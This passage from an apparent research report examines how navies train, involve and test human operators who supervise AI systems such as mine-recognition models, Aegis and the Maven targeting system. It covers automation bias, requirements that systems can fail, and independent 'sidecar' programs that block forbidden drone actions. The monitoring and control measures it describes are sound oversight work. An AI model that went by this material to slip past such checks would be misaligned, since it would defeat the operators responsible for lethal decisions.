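| Missed mine | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Harmless object, no alert | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 9 | 9 |
| Over-trust | | 9 of 16 (56%) | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| Under-trust | | 0 of 24 (0%) | 7 of 24 (29%) |

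Both operators get 31 contacts right, so an ordinary test would give them the same mark. But operator A accepts more than half of the software's errors, while operator B often rejects the software's correct answers. B is more dangerous in this example because B leaves six mines in the water and A leaves three. A wastes more of the divers' time by reporting six harmless objects as mines, compared with three for B.

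Operators may make some of these errors because they find mines hard to recognise. To find out, the instructor can show each operator similar pictures without the software. If A gets only four of the 16 difficult ones wrong, about five of A's nine errors probably come from following the software. If A still gets nine wrong, A needs more practice with sonar pictures. If B gets about seven of the other 24 wrong with or without the software, B is probably ignoring it.

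One session contains only four mines that the automated system misses, too few for a reliable score. An operator who catches half of such mines on average will catch none in one session out of 16. The instructor should combine the results of several sessions and score false alarms and missed mines separately, because Bahner's trainees improved at catching one type of failure and not the other.

The mixture is also unrealistic, because 40% of these contacts are mines and in a real search almost none are. Operators also need long, quiet sessions in which a mine appears perhaps once in several hours. To test calibrated trust, the instructor can run one session over sand, where the software is right 90% of the time, and another over rock, where it is right 60% of the time. An operator who changes equally few of the software's answers in both sessions is not adjusting to the seabed. The instructor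 can also play a commander who wants the lane open in ten minutes, and see whether the trainee still asks for a second look.

### Manual practice and time to train

Automation can also stop people from becoming skilled. Hawley and colleagues cite the psychologist Gary Klein's warning that it can hide the information experts use, slow novices' learning, and make both experts and novices passive. They do not settle whether operators should first learn the job on less automated equipment.

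The loss of skill may depend on how much of the task the system does. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared three aids that took over different amounts of a task. People generally did better with an aid, but those who had used the most automated one had trouble when they returned to manual work. If the same is true at sea, crews need the most manual practice with their most automated equipment, because normal use gives them little of it.

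A mine-hunting crew could get some of that practice in 40 minutes by searching 20 recorded pictures without the software, at two minutes a picture. The experiments do not show how often operators would need to do this, but a navy could find out from their scores. If operators detect fewer mines unaided each time they return to the task, they are not practising often enough.

Initial training takes far longer than any of these exercises. Hawley and colleagues cite an estimate that reaching even the first level of expertise in a complex job takes at least 5,000 hours of practice. When they wrote in 2006, a US Army officer could qualify to control a Patriot battery's fire after about eight months. An Israeli officer needed at least 31 months, including time in a unit, and then had to pass regular practical exams. Anyone who failed an exam came off alert duty automatically. American air traffic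 controllers on long-distance routes needed 28 to 40 months to qualify.

The comparison supports longer preparation but does not show how much longer. The Israeli figure includes general officer training, and Hawley and colleagues give no error rates for the two countries' crews. They say that neither the Israelis nor the air traffic authority necessarily had the right answer. Meanwhile, the US Navy's information warfare command has cut 13 weeks from the training timelines for certain electronic warfare and communications jobs, according to Taylor (2026), in *U.S. Navy embedding AI into Maritime Operations Centers, admiral says*. The cut could do harm if sailors had spent those weeks practising rather than waiting for a course.

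### Naval courses and careers

AI literacy is general knowledge of how models learn and why they fail. Qualification on a system means demonstrating the ability to operate that system safely. An officer can be AI literate without being qualified on a particular system. In an experiment by Bowers and colleagues, two groups were prepared before using the software. Within those groups, participants with AI experience averaged 1.45 out of 3 on a quiz about what the software would do, while those without it averaged 2.11. The groups were small, and experienced participants scored higher among people with no preparation, but the researchers suspected that some of the experienced participants had expected the software to behave like other software they knew.

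Much of the US Navy's recent teaching is closer to general AI literacy than to training in supervision. In July and August 2026, the Naval Academy ran its first "YP NEXT" training, in which future officers launched air, surface and underwater drones from 100-foot patrol craft. They used search patterns written in code to map the water, identify targets and simulate destroying threats, according to the US War Department, as the Department of Defense now calls itself. They also visited manufacturers and a special operations unit. The training gave them useful early experience, but the department does not mention testing whether they could tell when a drone's software was wrong. At a more senior level, Taylor reports that the Navy announced an applied AI master's programme at the Naval Postgraduate School, to begin in June 2026, for future leaders who will use AI in operations.

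The Navy created the robotics warfare specialist rating as a career field in 2024 and first recruited sailors who were already operating and maintaining uncrewed vehicles. CNA's *Addressing AI's Operational Challenges* reported in 2021 that the Navy had also recruited warrant officers, who are technical specialists, to operate its carrier-based uncrewed tanker. Hawley and colleagues had recommended something similar for air defence, citing the Army's warrant officer pilots, who keep flying throughout their careers while other officers move to staff jobs and command.

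A specialised career helps only if the Navy assigns people to equipment they know. CNA, a research organisation that works for the Navy, found that the personnel system generally treats sailors of the same occupation and rank as interchangeable. A robotics specialist who has spent three years with surface drones may therefore be assigned to an underwater unit with no experience of its sonar model. The problem is simpler for Belgium and the Netherlands, whose navies train mine-warfare crews together in Ostend and are buying the same new ships, which launch drones to hunt for mines. A sailor's knowledge of one country's equipment should largely carry over to the other's.

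### Requalifying after an update

A software update can make an operator's experience misleading. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) discusses the Boeing 737 MAX, whose new engine position changed how the aircraft flew. Boeing added software that made it handle like older 737s, which spared airlines the cost of training pilots for a new type. On two flights, a faulty sensor reading caused the software to push the nose down repeatedly, and everyone aboard died. Christianson and colleagues blame misplaced trust in the software. The case also shows that changing how a machine behaves without retraining its operators is dangerous, although training alone would not have corrected the design.

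Navies can receive updates to an AI model much more often than they receive new aircraft. If engineers can retrain a mine-recognition model in days, as Project AMMO aims to do, operators cannot take a month-long course after every update. Christianson and colleagues propose that militaries train and monitor AI operators continuously, as they do aircrew. CNA also expects near-constant training, which would make losing skills more expensive.

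Trainers can keep retraining after a model update manageable by concentrating on what has changed. Suppose the old and new versions of a model disagree about 300 of 10,000 test pictures. Those 300 include every picture on which the update corrected an error or introduced one. An operator could work through 40 of them in 80 minutes and learn where old habits no longer apply. If engineers have also changed the alert threshold, the operator needs a session with the new number of alerts.

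Operators need a fuller test when they move to new waters or use a new sensor, even if the software is the same. Air traffic controllers who move to another centre start their on-the-job training again, though experienced ones may finish it sooner. Similarly, a navy could require operators who move from a sandy seabed to a rocky one to pass a scored session with pictures of the new seabed before they supervise the model alone.

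### What training cannot fix

The research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as beginners and teams as well as individuals. Training may still reduce it, since Bahner's trainees made fewer errors of one kind. The review also found that people become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not overcome this, so a sonar operator who also has to answer the radio and steer a second drone may need one of those jobs taken away.

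Drzymala and colleagues report that Patriot operators typically work for 12 to 24 hours at a time on deployment but rarely monitor the system for long periods beforehand. Longer practice sessions would show crews how their attention fades but would not prevent it. Shorter watches would help more but require enough qualified people to take over.

Operators also cannot use information they never receive, as happened on Gettysburg. Kahn and colleagues treat the user as one of three sources of automation bias, along with the system's design and the organisation that uses it. If a display shows the model's label in place of the original sonar picture, even a well-trained sailor has nothing to check the label against.

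## Operators in requirements, design and model training

Engineers usually decide what a display shows long before a crew first uses it. Operators who join the project earlier can influence those decisions while changes are still easy.

Operators know how crews do the job, including the parts no manual covers. A designer who had heard from sailors about faults like those in Gettysburg's IFF might have added a warning that the equipment was showing stale information.

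Design also limits what an operator can do later. Even a vigilant operator cannot call off an attack if the software has no command for it. Boardman and McNeish cite Umbrello's view that control over a system's design is more stringent than control during use, because a person who can step in may not understand why the system behaves as it does.

Early changes should also cost less. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) argue in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* that finding risks late adds time and cost to a project, though they give no figures. The saving must depend on the change. Engineers can alter the colour of an alert cheaply at any stage. They can add the original sonar picture at the start of the project by redrawing a sketch, but once the drones are in service, the same change may require fitting them with more storage.

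Commanders can fairly be held responsible for an attack they approved on a model's advice only if they had some idea of how the model fails. Otherwise, a commander may become a "moral crumple zone", a term Boardman and McNeish borrow for a person who takes the blame for a system they could not really control.

### Operators as dog handlers

Wood (2026) argues in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that operators should be present while engineers train the model. Many AI systems are opaque, meaning nobody can follow how they reach an answer. Engineers can add software that explains the answers, but the explanations may be wrong, and the operator still has to decide whether to trust them. Wood points out that people already trust opaque partners, including each other and dogs. A soldier who works with an assault dog cannot read its mind but can often sense when it is about to misbehave, an ability Wood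 attributes to familiarity.

Wood argues that a military cannot buy a finished AI system and expect to use it responsibly. Training shapes how a system carries out a task, as it does with dogs. A hunting retriever told to fetch will bolt straight for the object, while a guide dog will first make sure its owner is safe, but someone who saw both fetch a ball on an empty lawn might not notice the difference. Operators should therefore know what data the engineers used, watch the system make mistakes, see how the engineers correct them, and try to trick or break it themselves. A sonar operator could test it with pictures of fish traps that had fooled experienced colleagues, or of mines half buried in gravel.

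Handlers also need to know more than how often the system hits its target. Wood gives the example of a system that reliably finds and strikes enemy vehicles but takes no account of civilians nearby. In service, an officer may order a handler to use the system, but the handler has to judge whether using it there would be lawful, and halt the strike if not. Wood thinks this makes the handler responsible for what the system does, just as a dog's handler is responsible for the dog's mistakes. After a mission, handlers would help technicians trace faults and have a say in any retraining.

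Wood accepts that the comparison has limits. A fault in networked software can spread to many weapons at once, and software fails because of bad data or jamming, not fear. Soldiers may also grow too attached to a machine; one soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a bomb-disposal robot. Wood calls the proposal a sketch and reports no trial of it.

The idea that handlers develop a feel for the system is hard to apply to a recognition model, because the model may give the same high scores in unfamiliar waters as in familiar ones, whereas a nervous dog visibly behaves differently. A handler can learn that marine growth causes the model to make mistakes and look for growth in the picture, but that is a fact about conditions that the handler could write down for others.

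Familiarity can also make handlers trust a model too much, though Wood's insistence on breaking the system partly addresses this. Handlers may even learn a model's weaknesses better during training than at sea, because the training pictures are labelled and a handler finds out about a missed mine at once. Bahner's trainees became warier only of the kind of failure they had experienced, so handlers would need to see the model fail in several ways.

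The number of operators is a bigger obstacle. A dog works with one handler or a few, but a navy might install the same model on 50 ships with eight operators each, and it could not bring all 400 into the laboratory. If it brought 20, and a third of those remaining moved to other jobs each year, about six would be left after three years, and engineers might have retrained the model many times by then. A more practical approach would use a small, changing group of experienced operators who try to make each new version of the model fail and turn its failures into exercises for everyone else.

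Wood's account of responsibility works best for the decision to use a system in a particular place, and less well for hidden defects. If an enemy corrupted the training data, or an engineer changed the alert threshold after the handlers had gone back to sea, blaming the handlers would create another moral crumple zone.

A navy could test the proposal fairly cheaply. One group of operators would attend the model's training, another would spend the same number of hours practising with the finished model, and both would then look for the model's errors on a new seabed. In an experiment by Bowers and colleagues, practice with the software barely raised scores, which is a reason for caution. If practising with the finished model worked as well as attending its training, most operators would not need to attend.

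### Dividing the work between people and machines

Human-systems integration is the engineering practice of designing equipment, crew size, tasks and training together. If a navy cuts a ship's crew because a recognition model saves work, for example, the ship also has fewer people to fight fires and stand watches. In *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2*, Tate and Cooke of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) observe that naval projects often consider displays and training too late.

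The work usually starts with a task analysis. An analyst watches and interviews operators, then lists each step of the job with the information it needs and the time it takes. Suppose an operator checking a sonar alert needs 20 seconds to open the picture, 45 to study the shape and shadow, 30 to find earlier surveys of the same spot and 25 to record a decision. Each alert then takes two minutes, so the operator can check 30 an hour. If engineers expect the model to raise 50 an hour, they know before writing any code that one operator cannot keep up. Software that found the earlier surveys automatically would raise the operator's limit only to 40, so the project would also need another operator, a slower search or a higher alert threshold.

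Designers then decide which steps to give to the machine. Frizell and Weir's *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2024) starts from the Fitts list of 1951, which compares the abilities of people and machines. According to the list, people are better at improvisation and judgement, while machines are better at speed, repetition and doing many things at once. Frizell and Weir consider the list still remarkably relevant, but parts of it have dated. For example, it rates people above machines at perceiving patterns of light and sound, a task navies now give to recognition models.

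Frizell and Weir also adapt a scale of automation from the car industry. At level 0 the machine only provides alerts and information, and at level 5 it runs alone in all environments. They advise against level 3, where the machine is in control and the operator monitors it, because people are poor monitors and the machine is likely to fail suddenly and in the most complex situations. A designer can create this arrangement by accident, for instance by automating two jobs in a team and giving one person both machines to watch.

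They are also wary of level 4, at which the machine runs alone only in selected environments. A car can hand control back at a planned point on the road, but a warship may have to do so just after a missile has hit it. The operator would need time to understand the situation and might be out of practice.

Crews cannot always avoid level 3, because a missile attack may leave time only for automatic mode. Mine hunting is easier to arrange well, because nobody has to take over at short notice if a drone searches alone and the operator examines its contacts afterwards.

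A ship can also use different levels of automation for different decisions. The Dstl project that Tate and Cooke describe looked for "hot spots" in an air-defence scenario, moments when speed or complexity would put the crew under most pressure. For each, the team considered the available time, the risk and the complexity before choosing between full automation and two kinds of support for a human decision. Varying the level seems more useful than setting a single one for the whole ship, provided the crew always knows which decisions are theirs.

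### Prototypes and failure analysis

An interface prototype can be a set of paper sketches or a working screen with invented data. Operators try to complete a task with it while designers note where they hesitate or misread something. The invented data should include wrong alerts and a broken link, because almost any display looks clear when everything works. Such tests can change a design, as when Cummings and Guerlain removed the missile recommendation from their next prototype.

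Engineers can look for failures before there is anything to test. Larwood and colleagues propose a method in which engineers draw what the person and the machine each observe, decide and do, and mark every point where information passes between them. At each point, the engineers ask how the machine's output could go wrong. For example, it might be inaccurate, change too much after a small change in the data, or not show its uncertainty. They also ask whether the person might ignore the output or use it in a way the designer did not intend. Then they trace the causes and effects of each failure.

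Their example is an imaginary air traffic system that recommends an order for landing aircraft. It was inspired by a December 2023 incident in which a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. One failure they analyse is that the controller cannot understand a recommendation in time. The controller may follow it anyway, or ignore it and, after several such episodes, stop considering the system's advice. A possible cause is that the recommended order keeps changing. Engineers could reduce this by making the software hold its recommendation until the data have changed by a set amount. The same remedy might help on a mine hunter if a contact's label kept switching between mine and rock as the drone passed.

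Larwood and colleagues wrote the method for engineering analysts and have not tested it with operators, who could add a good deal to it. For example, if an engineer listed an ignored alarm as a possible failure, a sailor might explain that the crew mutes that alarm whenever a helicopter lands.

### Requirements that a system can fail

Boardman and McNeish present example requirements that a NATO research group drafted for its six dimensions of control. These are more precise than "the operator shall supervise the system", which a project could meet by providing only a seat and a screen. One requires the system to give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation, predict what the system will do, decide and act. Each project has to replace the bracketed words with its own measurable criterion. Boardman and McNeish expect many of the tests to involve users in live or simulated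 conditions.

The table applies this approach to a drone that can destroy mines. All the figures are invented.

| | Requirement | Test with qualified operators |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Each alert shall show the original sonar picture, the model's score and the date of the last survey | Of 25 wrong and 25 correct alerts, operators reject at least 20 wrong ones and at most three correct ones |
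| Time | Each operator shall receive at most 25 alerts an hour, and the system shall wait for an answer | During a four-hour watch, operators complete every step of the check for 95% of alerts |
| Means to refuse | The drone shall not fire without approval, and one action shall cancel an approval | In 100 simulated attacks, every cancellation takes effect within two seconds and no drone fires unapproved |

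The first test measures what operators do with the information, because they may follow wrong advice even when the display shows everything they need. The test also limits how many correct alerts they may reject, so that an operator can't pass by rejecting every alert.

Specifying how long operators need to make a decision can reveal that a design gives them too little time, which a contract requiring only supervision would not reveal. A sea-skimming missile may arrive about 83 seconds after it comes over the horizon. Suppose the ship needs 13 seconds to establish a track and has to fire 40 seconds before impact, which leaves 30 seconds for a decision. If a task analysis shows that the crew needs 45 seconds to check the IFF, the contact's radar emissions and the schedule of friendly flights, they cannot finish all three checks in time. Designers might save time by putting the three on one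 screen, or commanders might set limits in advance on when the system may fire.

Users can supply the first draft of such requirements. In *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, published in 2026, the retired naval officer Babick argues that a destroyer's executive officer, its second-in-command, should insist on AI that works fully offline, shows its reasoning and the data behind it, and doesn't destabilise the ship's networks. It should measurably reduce the crew's workload and fail conspicuously enough for the watch to notice. The crew should also be able to work without it. Most of the uses Babick describes are in maintenance, reports, emergency procedures and training, but Babick also warns about crews that come to depend on AI to correlate radar and sonar tracks.

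Babick works for EdgeRunner and has experience with AI that runs on local hardware, so a demand for offline systems may benefit his employer. The demand is still sound, because ships often lose their communications links. Gettysburg's IFF failed without the watch knowing, which is a strong argument for making failures obvious to operators.

The executive officer's list still needs measurable requirements. A project could require the software to give the same answers after 72 hours without a satellite link, and time how long the watch takes to notice a fault introduced by testers. It is harder to make AI state its uncertainty reliably, since a model's confidence scores can be badly calibrated. The list also can't replace asking the sonar operators, who may care more about how quickly they can open a picture.

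### The Intelligent Ship project

Dstl's Intelligent Ship project explored how officers and several AI programs could run a warship together. *Intelligent Ship Phase 2* (Cooke and Tate, 2023) describes the project's second phase, which ended in 2022. Companies developed ten programs, including ones that planned a safe course, managed power and propulsion, predicted an enemy's next move and set priorities for repairing damage. Dstl added another that assessed threats and recommended responses. Engineers linked the programs through a shared network.

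Royal Navy officers who advise Dstl tried the system in four rounds of simulation. They played the commanding officer, two warfare officers, the officer of the watch and the marine engineer on a ship sent ahead of a carrier group to a blockaded strait. The English Channel stood in for the strait. In the last round they completed five runs. The programs exchanged information directly in some runs, while in the others each program advised an officer separately and the officers passed information between them.

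Tate, Purvis and colleagues report in *The UK's Intelligent Ship project* that the officers felt less rushed when the programs were connected, particularly in air defence and damage control. However, they seemed to have a poorer grasp of the situation during planning and transit, and they became less inclined to trust the automation. They may have lost track of plans they had not worked out themselves. But they did the connected runs first, so they may have understood more by the time they reached the unconnected ones. Cooke and Tate call the results only indicative because few officers took part, they had little training on the programs, and they never swapped roles.

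The project's practical lessons are more convincing. Dstl had held a competition to choose programs that covered a wide range of functions, so the software it received largely determined what each officer did. Some companies had built their programs to run alone and added a screen later. In the first two rounds, the software gave so little confirmation that officers checked with one another that it was doing its tasks. Engineers built a dashboard to show whether it was, but in the final round the servers could not run the dashboard alongside the other programs. Officers also could not tell whether a program had no answer or was still calculating, which affected their trust and their grasp of the situation. A status message might have fixed that.

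Cooke and Tate concluded that designers should consider operators early and throughout development. In its third phase, the project designed an air-defence team around the functions the team had to perform instead of the Royal Navy's existing roles and ranks. Tate and Cooke also suggest training operators and AI programs in parallel, so that operators learn the programs' limits while the programs learn from the operators' responses. The new team was still a concept when the project ended, and none of the experiments used realistic data. The project therefore shows that involving operators late can cause trouble, but it does not show how much involving them earlier would have helped.

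Operators can also limit a design by asking for a better version of what they already have. According to Tate and colleagues, Dstl's advisers and human-factors analysts decided against comparing the new software with current systems, partly because officers practised in the current process might judge the software only by how well it reproduced that process. Operators may also misjudge their own weaknesses, as the Patriot soldiers perhaps did when they ranked automation bias low among their problems.

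Designers can guard against this by asking operators about their problems before asking for solutions. A sonar operator can say which check the crew skips when busy, and an engineer may know a way to automate that check that the operator has never seen. The team should then measure how well operators perform with the new design, because the display they like best may not be the one they make the fewest errors with.

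### Soldiers and engineers on the Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video and other data. It marks possible targets and carries requests to strike them up the chain of command. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studies how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version during a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The research team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, and watched soldiers and developers work together at an exercise in June 2023.

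The corps set goals instead of fixed requirements. Developers worked in 90-day cycles of building, testing and feedback, timed to match military exercises. Company engineers sat beside soldiers, taught them the system and noted which features frustrated them. When soldiers saw an algorithm perform worse as the weather changed, they worked with the developers to improve it. Soldiers also switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy drop, which suggests that their trust was fairly well calibrated.

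Maven is the best available answer to the objection that consulting operators slows delivery. Soldiers gave much of their feedback during exercises, and leaders in government and industry often told Probasco that contact between operators and developers was a key reason for the project's success. But the study did not compare Maven with a similar project that left soldiers out. Maven had senior supporters, flexible contracts and companies that sometimes worked at a loss, which may also have helped.

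Involving operators also takes time away from their other duties. If 12 operators spent five days on each 90-day cycle, the total would be about 240 working days a year, slightly more than one full-time job. A navy could probably spare that much time across a fleet, but a single small ship could not.

Probasco reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity, but it quotes Probasco, so the claim rests on one study.

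The comparison is imperfect because the 20 people worked in exercises, while the larger cell fought a war. Probasco does not say how the corps measured performance and gives no error rate for either cell. The count of 20 presumably excludes the company engineers who kept the software running. The claim is good evidence that Maven removed a great deal of manual work, such as collecting data and moving it between systems, but much weaker evidence that 20 people can judge targets as carefully as 2,000.

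Army leaders hope that units using Maven will make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. If 20 people shared these decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Maven's accuracy in identifying objects is roughly 60%, according to Pentagon data reported in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). If each decision began with one identification, the 20 people would have to catch about 400 errors an hour.

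The Navy has joined Scarlet Dragon exercises, but Maven's development has mainly involved the army. A navy could copy the 90-day cycle fairly easily in an operations centre ashore. It would be harder on a ship, which has few spare bunks for engineers and may spend months away with a weak data link.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran in 2026, according to CSIS. One strike that day hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval site and had been inside the site's perimeter until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016.

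Accounts of Maven's role have changed over time. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and other sources who said analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review who blamed outdated imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI, among other things, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). In late October, the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry, and David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person had made the final decision.

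These accounts can all be true. Analysts may have left old information in a database, the software may have used it to recommend a target, and a person may have approved the strike without knowing that the building was a school. If so, that person did not make an informed judgement.

The soldiers' work on Maven could not rule out such an error. They had developed the system in exercises with practice targets, and it has changed since Probasco's study. In November 2024, Palantir, Maven's main software contractor, announced a partnership to bring Anthropic's language model Claude to classified networks. Military Times reports that by 2026 Maven was using Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. Feedback on the earlier version is not evidence that operators can properly check these newer functions.

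A requirement aimed at this kind of error would be easy to write. The display would show when a person last confirmed what each target building was, and the system would reject an approval if that date was too old. Crews would need people to make these checks. At 20 minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take about 333 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 42 analysts. That is about twice the size of the 20-person cell, but a small fraction of the 2,000 people the cell supposedly matched.

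## Operators in testing

Technical testing checks whether equipment meets its specification, usually with the people who built it operating it. In operational testing, representative users operate the equipment in realistic conditions. The purpose is to find out whether a weapon will be useful in combat, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the American watchdog group POGO. For a recognition model, testers need to know how well the crew and the model perform together, which they cannot work out from the model's score.

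### Why a good model can make a poor team

In a 2021 interview, General Mike Murray, who led the US Army's modernisation command, described a hypothetical gunner who had to identify 90% of vehicles on flash cards to qualify. Murray could not imagine a well-trained algorithm failing to beat that score. A person would then decide whether the algorithm was right.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the U.S. Naval Institute, Jatho and Kroll (2022) object that a gunner does more than name vehicles. The gunner also works out why something might be a target, and copes with dirt on the lens or a broken video feed. They ask how a gunner who scores 88% will respond under fire to an answer from a system that scores 98%.

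If there are only two possible answers and the gunner and the system make errors independently, they will disagree about 13.5% of the time, and the system will be right in 87% of those disagreements. A sensible gunner would soon learn to defer to the system, and the team would then score 98%, the same as the system alone. The gunner's approval protects against errors in the other 2% of cases only if the gunner can tell when the system is likely to be wrong, which neither score measures.

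A model with a lower score can even make a better team. Imagine a lane with 100 mines and an operator who searches the whole sonar strip and accepts every correct alert. Model A flags 95 mines, but the five it misses are almost buried and the operator misses them too. Model B flags only 90, but its ten misses are in plain view and the operator finds eight of them. The team finds 95 mines with model A and 98 with model B, because

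mines the team misses = mines the model misses × chance that the operator misses them too

Parts that work separately can also fail in combination. In Jatho and Kroll's account of the Vincennes shootdown, Aegis reassigned the airliner's original track number to a distant fighter. When someone asked about the old number, the operator correctly reported a descending fighter. If this account is right, a test of the operator's reading or of the radar's accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

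### What to measure

Testers need several measures because a crew can do well on one and badly on another.

| Measure | What testers record |
|---|---|
| Joint accuracy | Correct final decisions ÷ all decisions, with missed targets and false alarms also counted separately |
| Time to decide | Seconds from alert to decision, including the slowest cases |
| Wrong advice accepted | Share of wrong recommendations the operator follows (over-trust) |
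| Right advice refused | Share of correct recommendations the operator rejects (under-trust) |
| Failures noticed | Faults the crew reports ÷ faults the testers introduce, and how long each report takes |
| Workload | Operators' own ratings, and the tasks they drop when busy |
| Successful takeover | Times the crew finishes the job by hand soon enough ÷ times it has to take over |

If a crew accepts everything from a model that is right 97% of the time, the crew and model will have a joint accuracy of 97%, even though the crew has accepted all the wrong advice and may be unable to take over. Average decision times can also mislead. If a ship has 30 seconds to respond to a missile, a crew that averages 20 seconds may still be too late one time in ten.

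Testers should present the same contacts to a crew with the model, a crew without it, and the model alone. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the combination is better than either by itself.

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets the rules for operational testing of AI-enabled systems, covers most of these measures. Testers must assess whether users can predict what the system will do and whether they notice and react to unexpected behaviour. But the manual defines workload as how much work the system can handle, so a test team that followed the definition literally could overlook an exhausted sailor. Another passage does call for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators.

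### From the model test to the decision to field

Testing normally moves from cheap, controlled conditions to expensive, realistic ones. Testers first run the finished model on labelled data. Under the Pentagon's manual, developers and testers share one test set, but testers keep another that the developers never receive, because developers who can see a test set may tune the model to it, even without meaning to. The withheld set has to include faulty inputs and examples unlike the training data.

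Engineers next connect the model to a simulated ship, sensors and enemy. They can run thousands of encounters without a crew, disable a sensor or cut a data link, and find the conditions worth testing with operators. Operators then work through some of these in a simulator ashore, where testers know the right answers and can choose when the model's advice will be wrong.

A test at sea covers far fewer cases than a simulator, but it includes things the simulator's designers left out, such as a rolling console, a sonar operator called away to another job, or a fault that appears only when two systems share a network. For mine hunting, the navy can lay dummy mines in positions the crew doesn't know.

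Finally, someone outside the project compares the results with requirements set before the test and decides whether to field the system. Approval can be limited to certain conditions. For example, a navy might approve one version of a model for sandy seabeds and four-hour watches, and require another test before anyone uses it over rock.

### Choosing the test operators

The developers' experts make poor test operators because they know where the model fails. Suppose the model is wrong about 5% of contacts, and experts accept 10% of its errors while ordinary sailors accept 40%. A test with experts would show uncaught errors on 0.5% of contacts, but the rate in the fleet would be 2%. Operators who helped with the design have the same problem to a lesser degree, so a navy should keep some sailors away from the project until the test.

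For cybersecurity tests, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) calls for representative users in an environment like the one they will work in. That environment may include the maintainers, help desk, training and support documents that users will have. The same rule makes sense for AI. If company engineers sit beside the crew during the test but will not sail with the ship, the results will be better than the crew's performance at sea.

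Choosing crews by lot is better than asking for volunteers, who may be keener on the technology. Some trials should take place in the last hour of a night watch, with the radio busy and a commander asking for an answer. Testers should also run the same cases with rested crews so that they can separate the effect of tiredness from that of a bad display. Crews will know they are in a test and may be unusually alert, so it helps to hide a few wrong recommendations in days of routine work.

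### How much a clean result proves

Suppose crews complete 60 independent trials without a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 4.9%

If a test of 60 trials produces no failures, the true failure rate may be far lower than one in 20 encounters, but the test cannot rule out a rate that high at 95% confidence. For tests without failures, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. One failure in the 60 trials would raise the limit to nearly 8%.

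| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The trials also have to be independent, and at sea they rarely are. If six crews each complete ten trials, a crew that misunderstands the display may fail repeatedly, so ten trials with one crew tell testers less than one trial with each of ten crews. Statisticians allow for this with

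effective trials = trials ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of trials per crew and r measures how alike a crew's results are, from 0 to 1. With r at 0.2, the 60 trials are worth about 21, and the failure rate could be as high as 13%. More crews would help more than extra trials with the same six.

### Rare errors and software updates

An error that occurs once in 3,000 encounters has a 2% chance of appearing in 60 trials. At 20 trials a day, a ship would need 150 days at sea to complete the 2,995 trials needed to rule out a failure rate of 0.1%. Operators ashore could judge the same number of recorded sonar pictures in about 100 hours, at two minutes each.

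Simulation also lets testers create a rare fault on purpose. If IFF fails on 1% of watches, there is a 55% chance that it will never fail during 60 watches. Testers can instead make it fail in every simulated watch and see how often the crew notices. If crews miss the fault 30% of the time, then

watches with an unnoticed fault = 1% × 30% = 0.3%

The 1% has to come from records of equipment in service, but crews do not always report faults, as Gettysburg showed. The 30% is only as accurate as the simulator, which will not produce a failure its designers never thought of, however many times it is run. Testers therefore need to repeat some simulated cases at sea and check whether crews behave similarly.

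A software update weakens all this evidence because the trials involved the old version. Suppose the new model gives a different answer for 3% of contacts. If crews behave as before wherever the answer is the same, then

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of answers that changed

A limit of 5% rises to 8%. Another 60 successful trials, all on contacts whose answers changed, would bring the limit back to just over 5%, though with slightly less confidence because the new limit combines two estimates. Testers can therefore concentrate on the changes, as operators can when they requalify, unless engineers have also moved the alert threshold.

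### Testing what a system must never do

Most requirements describe what a system should achieve. The Naval Postgraduate School thesis *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (Fasano and Silva, 2026) argues that autonomous underwater drones also need "negative requirements", which describe what they must never do. A drone might have to stay out of a restricted area, keep away from seabed cables, or abandon its mission when its sensors deteriorate. Such rules matter more underwater because an operator often cannot intervene.

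Fasano and Silva want engineers to trace each prohibition to a specific hazard, law or policy and then try to make the drone violate that prohibition. Testers would feed the drone false sensor data, disable equipment and put it in extreme situations. They would recheck every prohibition after each model update.

The thesis also proposes a separate program, called a sidecar, that runs beside the AI and blocks forbidden actions. A different contractor could write it, so that the company rewarded for the drone's performance would not also control its limits. Engineers could retrain the AI without changing the sidecar.

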